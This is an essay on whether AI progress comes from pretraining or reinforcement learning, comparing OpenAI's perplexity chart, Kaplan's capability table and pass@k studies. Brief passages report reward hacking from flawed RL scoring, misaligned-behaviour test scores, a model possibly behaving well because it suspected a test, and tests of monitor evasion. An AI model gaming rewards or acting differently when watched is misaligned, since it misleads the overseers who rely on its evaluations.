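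The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could account for most of the slow decline in perplexity. Perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI went from a chatbot that was unreliable at school mathematics to reasoning models that could work as programming agents.

People who think labs have moved beyond next-token prediction can point to this flat stretch of the chart. thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. But a flat loss can hide progress in pretraining, because a lab that reaches the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model has improved its pretraining.

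From GPT-5.3 onwards, the chart supports the opposing view. Loss fell quickly, and the mathematical results came while it was falling. A critic could say that OpenAI went back to next-token prediction as soon as it could.

There is some evidence that OpenAI never meant to leave pretraining. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, spare computing power had also built up, which let OpenAI follow Spud with one or more larger runs within five or six months. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work, though he says AI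 has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

If gw is right, the flat years are poor evidence that OpenAI had lost faith in pretraining. They may show only that it couldn't make a larger run work.

The fall in loss and the rise in measured ability have also sped up at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the ECI nor METR's own index sped up to match when the loss began to plunge in 2026.

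On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI may have relied mostly on this skill in one period and on lower loss in the next, and an index that doesn't limit output length would show both as steady progress. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain both mismatches without making either pretraining or RL irrelevant.

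### What a single dataset can measure

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own codebase, which it knows isn't on the internet. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 that Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff explained that a model that has memorised the test will look better at prediction than it is. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code).

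Keeping the codebase secret solves the memorisation problem but creates others. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of models trained on so little of it. For the same reason, readers should be slightly careful about the right-hand end of the chart. A lab that adds more or better code to its training data will get a lower loss on a codebase even if its model improves much less at history or law.

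Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They chose to compare the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. OpenAI's chart does compare models by loss on a fixed dataset, though the models all come from one company and none of them should have seen the test data.

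Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and the model's average loss is 0.9 per token. Another splits it into 225 longer tokens, and the model's average loss is 1.0. Both models have a total loss of 225, so they predicted the file equally well, but the second has a worse perplexity. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change of tokenizer could have hidden some improvement in the flat stretch of the chart.

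Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes avoids the problem. Mustafa Suleyman suggested this when he published a figure for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Microsoft tested the model on OpenAI's dataset, with permission, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the only direct comparison between two companies' models so far.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord is right. Anthropic's figures, which use different data, give Mowshowitz some support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

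### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws and arguably did as much as anyone to make loss the field's preferred measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he disagrees with Pachocki's proposal that labs set common limits based on loss, arguing that it misses too much of what makes a model capable.

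To show this, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below are from 机器之心's report on his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
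| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because Anthropic and OpenAI use different datasets. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models in their public setups, so small differences in score between the companies don't mean much.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, while allowing o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the same pair and attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

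The table also contains evidence for pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked o1's long reasoning stage, and a fall of 0.028 in loss from the first to the second went with a gain of 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have produced a gain of about 50 points even without better RL. The actual gain was about 27. The index may not be evenly spaced, and the models differ in other ways, but the gain in ability for a given fall in loss is clearly not constant, so it is risky to forecast AGI by extending the loss curve.

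Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily make their loss look worse than it is, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by testing on oddly formatted data. Customers don't choose a model for its loss figure, so making the figure worse would do a company almost no harm.

His third objection is a warning about RL. If labs could no longer improve the base model, they could build on smaller and cheaper ones and push RL much harder, or even slip next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the scoring of just one can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. He compared four Claude models that went through this later training at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better, fell as the base model got stronger:

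- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

Kaplan treats this as preliminary. 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan wants labs to combine several measures, including benchmarks taken after RL and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

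In the exchange, Anthropic's position is further from bare next-token scaling than OpenAI's is in Pachocki's essay. Kaplan gives more evidence of this when he discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far fewer. He also says that most recent gains have come from better algorithms. But he doesn't say that RL creates abilities, and Pachocki can explain every row of the table by saying that o1 and o3 brought out abilities latent in GPT-4o.

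### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

Researchers have tried to settle this by giving a base model many attempts at each problem. The base model should solve the same problems as the RL-trained model at least occasionally if RL only draws out existing abilities, but should never solve some of them if RL adds new ones. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

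Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the best-known version in April 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. As the number of attempts grew into the dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually passed them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

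An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. RL concentrates the model on the approach that works for the first problem, which raises its success rate there to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

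Yue and colleagues found something close to this in one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The base model solved 23 problems, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those and no others. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve, so the test can detect new abilities.

Another experiment from 2025 supports the view that RL brings out abilities a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from something the model could already do, in particular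 its habit of reasoning in code. Random rewards failed to help models from other families, so results from Qwen alone are not enough to show that RL works this way in general.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du used no training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method raises the probabilities of a base model's complete answers to a power, which favours the answers that were already likely. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.84 and 0.16. On the same 500 problems, this raised the same Qwen model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after RL. The method needs a lot of extra computation for every answer, so RL would still be worth using even if it taught the model nothing.

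### Stricter grading and longer training

The first reply to Yue and colleagues was that base models may have reached correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, and found that the base model had at least one sound solution for most of the hard problems they inspected.

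In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (June 2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL solved more of the AIME problems than its base model, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The result depends on how well the grading model spots bad reasoning, but checking the reasoning removes much of the advantage that a base model gets from guessing.

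The second reply was that the RL training had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Their paper, *ProRL*, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

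ProRL also found tasks that behaved as Yue and colleagues had described, mostly in mathematics, where the starting model was already strong. The clearest expansion came on tasks where it was weak. The starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so the experiment shows that long RL can go beyond an earlier stage of training, but that stage may not have been pretraining alone.

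RL is hard to use on a problem that a model never solves, because every attempt scores zero and the training has nothing to reinforce. In September 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues tested this with programming puzzles that a small model failed even over many attempts. The model began to learn when they gave it partial credit for each test a program passed, and after a long period of little progress its accuracy rose abruptly. RL could teach the model to solve these puzzles, but only after someone had designed a reward for partly correct programs.

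Experiments with invented skills avoid the problem of not knowing what was in the pretraining data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model made-up functions that alter strings of letters, then used RL to train it to apply two in a row. This also made it better at applying three or more in a row, which it had never practised. RL on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems. The model already knew the individual functions, but it appears to have learned to combine them through RL.

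In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue published *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, which helps explain much of the disagreement. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they controlled all the training data. RL raised success over 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points on problems slightly harder than the model could manage, but added little on problems that pretraining already covered well. RL also enabled models to apply a skill in an unfamiliar setting if about 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if almost none did.

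By that account, Yue and colleagues and the Nvidia team could both be right about the models they tested. Pretraining would also be essential to what RL achieves, which partly supports Pachocki, though his word "elicit" is too weak for a gain of 42 points.

### Evidence from the largest models

All these models are tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. The best recent evidence from large models comes from comparisons like Kaplan's, where the base stays about the same and the later training changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, extended this work in late 2026 by separating the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit the second jump to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be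 the same RL speed-up arriving later.

If that is right, large-scale RL may have doubled the speed of progress at two labs, though other things changed too. Epoch AI found no acceleration in scores on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent RL hasn't trained them for. A general gain in intelligence should have shown up on those tasks too, while a gain limited to particular ways of working might not have. Such a limited gain could come from new skills or from old ones that RL had made reliable.

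Large models also provide evidence that pretraining builds reasoning directly. OpenAI found that as loss falls, a model can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this finding.

Part of the dispute is over what "latent" means. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so in a strict sense any answer it could write is latent. If a task takes 50 decisions in a row and a base model gets each one right half the time, it would complete the task about once in 10^15 attempts. If RL raises each decision to 99%, the model completes the task 61% of the time. Pachocki could call that elicitation, since the base model already made each right choice half the time, but an employer would call it a new ability. Whether an ability is latent can be tested only once someone specifies how many attempts the base model gets.

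The long tasks that labs now care about are very different from a contest problem with a three-digit answer, so we can't use a thousand attempts at AIME to measure how much RL contributes to an agent that works for a day. For a better test, OpenAI could give the base model behind its mathematical results many attempts at the open problems that the finished model solved, use a proof checker to rule out lucky guesses, and publish how often the base model succeeds.
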